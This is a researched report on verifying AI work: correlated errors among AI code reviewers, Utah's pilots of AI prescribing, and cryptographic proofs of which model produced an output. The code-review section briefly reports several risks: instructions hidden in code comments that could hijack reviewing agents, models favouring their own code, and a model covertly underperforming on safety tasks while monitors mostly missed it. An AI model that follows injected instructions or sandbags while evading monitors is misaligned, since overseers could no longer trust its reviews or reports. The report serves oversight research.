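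These services spread quickly. By March 2026, eleven months after launch, Copilot had completed 60 million code reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. It accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Agents are also increasing the number of changes that need review. They now start 40% of pull requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe*. In November Anthropic released another set of review agents in beta, which Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

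An automatic review can go unread. Since April, GitHub's usage metrics have distinguished users who interact with Copilot's reviews from those who only receive them (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users*, 2026).

The companies' own figures suggest that the comments are useful. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer later said they would not have caught it alone. The agents found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50.

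GitHub judges the quality of Copilot's reviews by developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, by whether developers fix the flagged problems before merging, and by internal tests on known problems. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. Some of those changes are presumably fine and others contain defects that it missed, but reactions to comments can't show how many, so measuring false acceptance requires code with known defects.

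### When both reviewers miss the same defect

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may approve a defective change without any sign of doubt. His main remedy is to run several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and merge a change only if they all approve. How much this helps depends on how often the agents miss the same defects.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of the defects, and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is

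p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times as high. The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation.

| Correlation between misses | Defects both reviewers miss, out of 100 |
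|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 |

Two agents can miss the same defect because it is hard for anyone to see or because both misread a vague request in the same way. Agents from different companies can also miss the same defects because their models are trained on much of the same text and code. People's mistakes can overlap too. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

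### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

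Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.39). The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. People also disagree about some of the sentences, so the models' apparent errors on those may partly reflect ambiguous questions.

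Other studies find even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

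That last figure matters for code review, where reviewers don't have to vote. Under Monperrus's rule, a single objection blocks a change, so only one agent needs to notice the defect. But one mistaken agent can also block a good change.

None of these tasks is code review, but two studies of programs come closer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Letting groups of five programs vote on each answer raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to conflict with what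 Kim and colleagues found. The tasks differ, and most of the twelve models were small or old, so it isn't clear which result applies to current reviewers.

The other study, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. The agents wrote programs that decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight programs passed a first screen of 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

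Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from different agents and in different programming languages contained this mistake. A reviewing agent that would have made the same mistake may well approve the code.

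Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions, because a vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The improvement is smaller than it looks because one bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it did less to prevent failures from shared mistakes, and each of the worst 5% of trios failed on exactly 419 inputs.

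### Reviewing one's own code

A model that reviews its own work is the least independent reviewer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they judged a code change to be safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. They also approved insecure changes more often, especially when the code came earlier in the same conversation.

Some favouritism may result from the correlated errors described above. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. A judge that believes a wrong answer marks it as correct when another model gives it, and telling the judge to be impartial wouldn't prevent this.

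Starting a new session is an easy way to hide who wrote the code, but the benefit is uncertain. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no significant difference between having a model review its own work in the original conversation and having it do so in a new one.

As with proof checkers, the joint-miss calculation does not hold if someone chooses defects that will get past the reviewers. Monperrus warns that someone could hide an instruction to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. Several copies of the same reviewer could all follow it, and he notes that no defence fully solves the problem. The model that wrote the code may also conceal poor work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covertly poor work on such tasks.

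### Planted errors and false alarms

Song directly measured how many errors AI reviewers miss by planting 150 errors in a total of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, far more than either 4% or 12%. In Song's earlier work, a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

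These results need some caution because Song is the sole author and excluded one set of reviews after finding most of its text in the script that created the files. The study also matched findings to planted errors automatically, by location and keywords, which can miss correct findings that are worded differently. It does contradict Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic", since two fresh sessions of the same model found noticeably different errors.

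Osmani reports another comparison, in which an engineer ran four commercial review tools on 146 real pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should combine tools that work differently.

That may be good advice, but very low overlap is also a warning sign. If four independent tools each caught 80% of the real defects, all four would flag 41% of them. If every flag in this comparison marked a real problem and the tools were independent and equally good, each would have found only about 4% of the problems. Some flags were probably false alarms or matters of taste, and two tools may have reported the same problem on different lines. The result doesn't show that four tools together catch nearly everything.

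Published detection rates vary greatly. Osmani cites a benchmark in which Greptile caught about 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms. In a different benchmark, CodeRabbit had the best detection rate, and about half of its findings were correct. Anthropic reports a much lower error rate, with under 1% of findings incorrect, but it counts only findings that engineers chose to mark. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, so false alarms aren't limited to a few products.

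### Evidence from an independent verifier

A team can ask an agent for tests that anyone can rerun, rather than for an opinion on the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes such a process, in which a builder agent writes the program, a separate verifier agent gathers evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it.

Before any code exists, the person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what the program must guarantee and what evidence would be enough. For example, retrying a payment must never charge the customer twice. The verifier first writes tests from the specification alone, so that the builder's code can't influence them. It then reads the code and adds tests aimed at weak points. If a test fails, the builder receives the input that caused the failure but, as with StrongDM's hidden scenarios, not the test itself.

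At the end, a release report lists which guarantees hold, which the program violates and what nobody checked. In the payment example, the report might show that a retry after a timeout creates two charges, and that nobody tested simultaneous retries on several servers. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so a person could read it even when the code is too long to read.

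Sion and April tested whether an independent verifier produces better evidence than the builder. They didn't test the contract or the report. The experiment used three small web services with ten requirements each: one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, giving 15 programs. To compare the tests, Sion and April used 46 planted faults, each a small change to a correct version of a service. Other AI models had written two of the services and their faults.

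The table shows how many faults each set of tests detected and how many of the 15 programs it would have blocked from release. All 15 programs passed the researchers' own tests, so Sion and April treat every block as a mistake.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Programs blocked | Blocked after fixing the test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model in a fresh session, from the specification only | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
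| Same model in a fresh session, with access to the code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model in a fresh session, both stages | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The full two-stage verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. In the documents service, for example, the builder correctly made the code that prevents duplicate payments specific to the user, but never tested this. A planted fault that made the code specific to a single login session therefore passed the builder's tests. Across this fault and a similar one, the verifier succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the builder in none.

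GPT-5.5, the model from a different company, detected fewer faults than Claude did in a fresh session. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. Together with Song's results, this finding suggests that a second model's skill matters at least as much as how it differs from the first.

Most of the mistaken blocks came from a bug in the software that ran the tests. It called every test without its inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on any program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. With these tests run properly, the two-stage verifier still blocked 8 of the 15 programs. After Sion and April then removed every test that failed on their reference version of the service, 2 programs remained blocked. Both had failed tests that required unusual password characters, a point the specification left open.

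Only 0.7% of the two-stage verifier's tests were wrong about the specification. But if a program must pass every one of 100 tests to be released, and each test has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, a correct program has about a 50% chance of being blocked.

The study could not measure how often such a gate would stop a defective program, because the builder never produced one. It does show that a verifier can help with the specification gap. In 91% of runs, verifiers that began with the specification alone raised at least one question about its meaning, such as whether an empty duplicate-payment code is valid. A person can answer such questions before anyone relies on the program.

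Sion and April could remove invalid tests because they had a reference version of each service. An ordinary project wouldn't have one and would have to rely partly on the builder's objections. In this study the builder correctly recognised that the test runner was at fault and left its code alone. But a builder that has misunderstood the specification may object just as firmly to a valid test, and somebody then has to decide which agent is right.

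## Utah's prescribing pilots: doctors' review withdrawn in stages

Utah is trying a statistical substitute for human review in medicine. At first, doctors check every decision an AI system makes. If the system does well, they check fewer, until most prescriptions can reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a rule for one company for a limited time, mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. It has done this for two kinds of prescribing. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The company signed its agreement in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions for it, and that pilot began on 5 October 2026. (Legion Health and August AI also have renewal pilots.)

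### From full review to samples

Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a user proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a record of dispensed drugs. It then asks the user about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. A case goes to a doctor if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is too complex for the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

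Nolla's users upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions, and the app scores how severe their acne is. Users who don't improve go to one of the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The limits in the table come from the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) and *Frequently Asked Questions*. The description of Nolla's stages comes from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

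| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each one first | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Permitted drugs | About 190 common maintenance drugs | Creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
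| Excluded | Controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics | All oral drugs; patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne |

Accounts of the stages differ. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers "approximately 500" further patients, which would extend it to about the 600th patient. The office's FAQ describes monthly samples of at least 10% for pilots of this kind, and two doctors approving each prescription in the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase of Doctronic's pilot, although the agreement requires them to review all of the next 1,000 patients.

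Reaching the number isn't enough to advance. According to the FAQ, a pilot like Nolla's must also show at least 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, with no missed "hard stops", which are fixed rules that block a prescription. Doctronic's agreement lists the AI's match rate with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, and the office must approve each move to the next phase. Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months.

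### Who is responsible for a bad prescription

Before enrolling patients, a company must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes decisions by AI. Patients can still sue. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Nolla's contract with the office, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers.

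A licensed doctor's name also appears on every prescription. According to the FAQ, this puts an accountable practitioner behind each order, and the licensing standards for these doctors "are untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement, under which the state's licensing division will not enforce several conduct rules against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The company's liability and insurance therefore matter more than the doctor's name on the prescription.

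The companies pay for the doctors' review, so they have a strong reason to want less of it. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and $39 for a video visit with a doctor, so the renewal fee won't pay for much of a doctor's time.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases show

Suppose each decision has the same chance p of being wrong, and the decisions are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

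(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the probability of a clean run is 5%, which is about 3/n. At any higher error rate, a clean run would be less likely than that.

| Cases reviewed, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

A hundred cases without an error are weak evidence, because a system that gets one decision in 50 wrong would still have a 13% chance of a perfect record over 100 patients. The AI would also meet Utah's 95% standard if doctors disagreed with it on 5 of 100 cases, but the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would then be about 10%.

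Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients was also weak because it covered about 190 drugs, which averages little more than one patient per drug. The office has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions. If the groups are the nine or so classes in the agreement's drug list, the new rule requires about 2,250 prescriptions in total, which is a big improvement. But common blood-pressure pills could still make up most of the cardiovascular group's 250, so rarely used drugs in that group could advance with few prescriptions of their own.

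The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If the system misses a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on all three of that patient's renewals, so they aren't three independent cases.

### Sampling after doctors step back

Once most prescriptions go out unreviewed, the office depends on samples to notice problems. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 300.

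| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of an error in a sample of 50 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | about 150 |
| 1% | 39% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |

How well a sample detects errors depends on the number of cases in it, not the percentage reviewed. Ten percent of 200 prescriptions is only 20, and if 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a sample that size would include an error just 18% of the time. Ten percent of 10,000 is 1,000, which is plenty. Small pilots should therefore review a larger share of their cases than big ones, rather than the same fixed percentage.

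It is also hard to notice a system getting worse. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the average number of errors in a sample of 50 would rise from 0.5 to 1, and nobody could distinguish that from luck in a single week. Combining results over several months would help, provided the system stayed the same.

As with code review, checking a random tenth of the decisions leaves most errors in place unless a pharmacist or patient notices them. In pilots like Nolla's, the state requires the company to report a severe event within 24 hours, which returns the whole system to full review by doctors. This safeguard works only if somebody connects the harm with the prescription.

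### Why the real error rate could be higher

The 3/n bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 100 cases puts the upper bound on the error rate at 5% instead of 3%, and finding none in 500 puts it at 1% instead of 0.6%. Doctors who have agreed with the system many times may also check less carefully, as reviewers of AI-written code seem to.

Even a careful doctor who reads only what the AI collected can't tell that the patient forgot to mention a pregnancy. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, made a similar point, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Adding more reviewers wouldn't catch these problems if they all read the same file.

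Other harms appear only later. In its memo, the office proposed that people on long-term prednisone see a doctor at day 60, partly to check for bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands. A doctor reviewing the renewal the same afternoon cannot detect either. The stages count patients or prescriptions, so a popular service could pass through them in a few weeks, before slow harms develop. Also requiring a minimum period of follow-up would make sense. Nolla is better placed to notice later harms because it checks in with patients every week and acne is easy to see.

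Rare but severe errors are the hardest to rule out. If one renewal in 10,000 caused serious harm, there would be an 88% chance that none of the first 1,250 did. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. At that rate, about three of every 30,000 renewals would cause serious harm.

The people using the service can also change. The office acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among Doctronic's users, and early volunteers may be healthier or better organised than those who come later. Fadul hopes Nolla can eventually treat patients as young as 13, who aren't in the current pilot. Some users may also lie. The office disclosed on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside team found potential vulnerabilities when it tried to trick Doctronic, though the office judged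 that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. As with proof checkers, an error rate measured on ordinary cases doesn't apply to someone searching for answers that get past the system.

Finally, the AI can change. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't restart the count of reviews after one. A minor correction may not justify another 250 reviews in every group, but a new underlying model probably does, or at least justifies rerunning old cases to see where its decisions differ.

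### The first five months of renewals

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. For every 1,000 requests, Fierce Healthcare's percentages work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewing 720. The first doctor agreed with 655 of these and wanted more information on the other 65.
- A second doctor then looked at those 65. For about 22, neither doctor was satisfied.
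- The AI declined 280. Doctors agreed with 193 of these decisions and considered the other 87 overcautious.

At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure favors the AI because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had disagreed, so the second review could only raise it. The first doctor alone approved 91%, which is a better measure and falls short of the 95% that the FAQ sets for pilots like Nolla's. Including the cases the AI declined, the first doctor agreed with about 85% of its decisions.

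A doctor can want more information about a prescription that turns out to be fine, so these numbers don't show that 9% of the renewals were wrong. In the spring, the office reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic. The office has started an independent review.

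It would also help to compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones. Doctors sometimes approve refill requests from a queue with little individual attention, and the published results don't include an error rate for ordinary renewals. The state could mix AI and human renewals and ask outside doctors to judge them without knowing which were which, much as METR did with code.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, given how many denials were overcautious. That would help some patients, but a looser setting might approve some of the 193 cases that doctors agreed the AI should decline, as well as the 87. The agreement rate from the first five months was measured on the stricter system.

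### How a short drug list lowers the burden of proof

The acceptable error rate depends on how often errors cause serious harm. Suppose the state wants fewer than one serious harm per 100,000 prescriptions. If one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the system can be wrong 1% of the time, and about 300 cases without an error are enough to support that rate. If one wrong decision in ten leads to serious harm, the error rate has to be below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 cases without an error. A pilot in which doctors must first review each prescription can reach 300 cases but not 30,000.

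Nolla's list is meant to stay near the first case. A mistaken prescription for azelaic acid will usually lead to a few lost weeks and some irritated skin. Utah excluded isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so it doesn't have to show that the AI almost never gives it to a pregnant patient. A short list also leaves fewer combinations of drugs and conditions to test, and makes it practical to write fixed rules for each one. Fadul mentions that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests are useful evidence of the AI's skill, but not of how real patients will describe themselves.

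Doctronic can rely on an earlier clinician's diagnosis, while Nolla's AI has to make its own and could mistake another skin condition for acne. But Doctronic's list includes more dangerous drugs, such as blood thinners, where an error can be fatal.

The office argues in its memo that full medical records would add only modest protection, because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it proposes requiring current laboratory results before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The list evidently wasn't as safe as the office assumes. After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, which has since come off the list.

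### Objections from doctors and the argument from access

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service had launched. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Otherwise patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

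The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when a doctor will no longer review every renewal. The office and the board have since set up a working group that sees new proposals before the office approves them.

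Other doctors want conditions more than a ban. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts think AI prescribers should meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises an article by researchers who worry about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose health changes quickly. They also ask whether the federal Food and Drug Administration should review the system as a medical device. Utah says its agreements affect only state rules.

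The state and the companies mainly reply that many people can't easily see a doctor. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) cites the company's figure that new patients in major cities nationwide wait about 26 days for an appointment. Some people stop taking their medicine as a result, and the office cites an estimate that 125,000 people die each year in the United States because they don't take drugs as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription, including cost and waiting.

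The office also cited access as its reason for not requiring full medical records. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. The office recommended that Doctronic ask users to share their records or have a free video visit, and record why any users decline. It noted that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with limited information. But it conceded that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that past records matter most for long-term illness. The recommendation seems reasonable for an allergy pill but much less so for a blood thinner.

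The access argument is strong for someone who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure medicine, because a system that makes somewhat more mistakes than a doctor could still leave that person clearly better off. The argument is weak for someone who has a doctor and finds the app more convenient, because the AI then has to be about as safe as the doctor it replaces. Nobody has published how many of Doctronic's users fall into each group, and in the spring the office had no robust evidence of benefits. The reasons people give for not sharing their records could help estimate the numbers, since one of them is having no previous provider, but it would be better to ask every user what they would have done without the service.

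## Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an output

A team that relies on an AI reviewer, or a state that has approved one version of a prescribing system, needs to know that the approved model is the one that ran. But someone who uses a model over the internet receives only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what that person can't tell: which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it made its random choices as promised. *FlashProve-Next* (Liang Song, 2026) adds whether the provider used hidden prompts and whether it delivered the amount of reasoning the customer paid for. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) points out that providers have a motive to cheat because smaller models cost less to run.

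The customer could run the model again and compare the outputs, but that takes expensive hardware and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to rerun the model because checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication. Checking a claim that AB = C, where all three are n × n matrices, takes about n³ multiplications if the checker multiplies A by B the usual way. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check, in which the checker picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always match. Br is a single column, so the checker never multiplies A by B. The test needs only three products of a matrix and a column, or about 3n² multiplications, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm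 for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains.

Here is an example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed C = [19 22; 43 51].

The last entry should be 50. There are four possible choices of r.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
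| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

This wrong C passes half the time, and no wrong C can do better. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong. Choose every entry of r except the jth. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 then changes row i of A(Br) and row i of Cr by different amounts, so they can match for at most one of the two values. (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the same argument.)

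With k independent trials, a wrong C passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty trials bring this below one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take about 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the trillion needed to multiply the matrices again. The saving is smaller in practice because AI chips are especially efficient at large matrix products. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the check's relative overhead on three kinds of chip and found that it falls as the matrices grow but is higher in the 16-bit format common in AI.

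The bound holds for every wrong C, including one designed to fool the checker. Neither sampling Utah's prescriptions nor using several proof checkers offers this guarantee. However, the bound holds only if the provider settles on C before learning r. A provider who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without failing the check.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

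Freivalds' test can't verify a secret model's answer by itself, because the checker needs the matrices and some of them contain the weights. The test also doesn't check the other calculations a model does between matrix products, such as rounding. When a model writes one token at a time, it mostly multiplies a matrix by a single column. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test saves no computation in that case, because preparing it takes as much work as redoing the multiplication.

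In a proof of inference, the provider first publishes a short fingerprint, called a commitment, that ties it to one set of model weights. For each request, it also commits to the intermediate results and proves that each follows from the earlier ones.

For matrix products, many systems, including *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), use the sum-check protocol. Every entry of C is a sum of products. In each round, the protocol uses a random number from the checker to replace a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long. After 30 rounds, a claim about a billion terms is reduced to a claim about a single value, which the checker can compare with the commitments. A false claim survives a round only if the random number is one of a few unlucky values, and in Sable the checker draws from about 2¹²⁴ possible values. For rounding and similar steps, the provider can prove that each input-output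 pair appears in a fixed table.

To turn this exchange into a file that anyone can check later, the provider computes each "random" number by hashing its messages so far. It can't choose a message to suit the number, because changing the message changes the number. But it can try many versions of a message in private, so the one-in-a-million error rate from 20 Freivalds trials would be far too high. Sable's error bound is 2⁻¹⁰³.

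A zero-knowledge proof also masks the values it contains, so the checker learns that the claim is true and nothing more about the weights.

### FlashProve's performance

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

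The table compares FlashProve with Sable, which does not hide the weights. Most of FlashProve's figures come from papers by Solberg and by Merbaum and colleagues, though Solberg developed Sable. Anthropic measured the overhead, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion |
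| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 58.8 s alone; about 221 s for a batch of 24 | 92.5 s |
| Checking time on one processor core | About 21 s | 19 s |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Overhead against ordinary running | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Earlier proofs took much longer. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *DiFR* (2025). Anthropic says the only earlier proof for the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

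However, FlashProve's default proof covers 1,024 tokens of text but checks only one token of output, the model's most probable next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops and the random sampling, which depends partly on a number the customer supplies.

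Both systems also prove outputs from a modified version of the model. The proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas ordinary AI chips round slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so the same model can give different results. On two sets of text, the most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. These differences don't necessarily make the answers worse, and Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But the proofs apply to what customers receive only if the provider serves them the modified model. Song is trying to prove ordinary serving directly, but so far one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds of GPU time.

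Customers have to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. They also wrote two checkers, a slow reference version in Lean and a fast one in C++. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A bug in the program that creates the proofs is less dangerous to customers, since a sound checker would reject a false proof, but the bug could still leak the provider's weights.

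### Proving a random sample

If proving a reply takes 72 times the GPU time of generating it, proving one reply in a hundred would add 72% to the provider's computing bill. Proving one in a thousand may be enough, and would add 7 to 9%.

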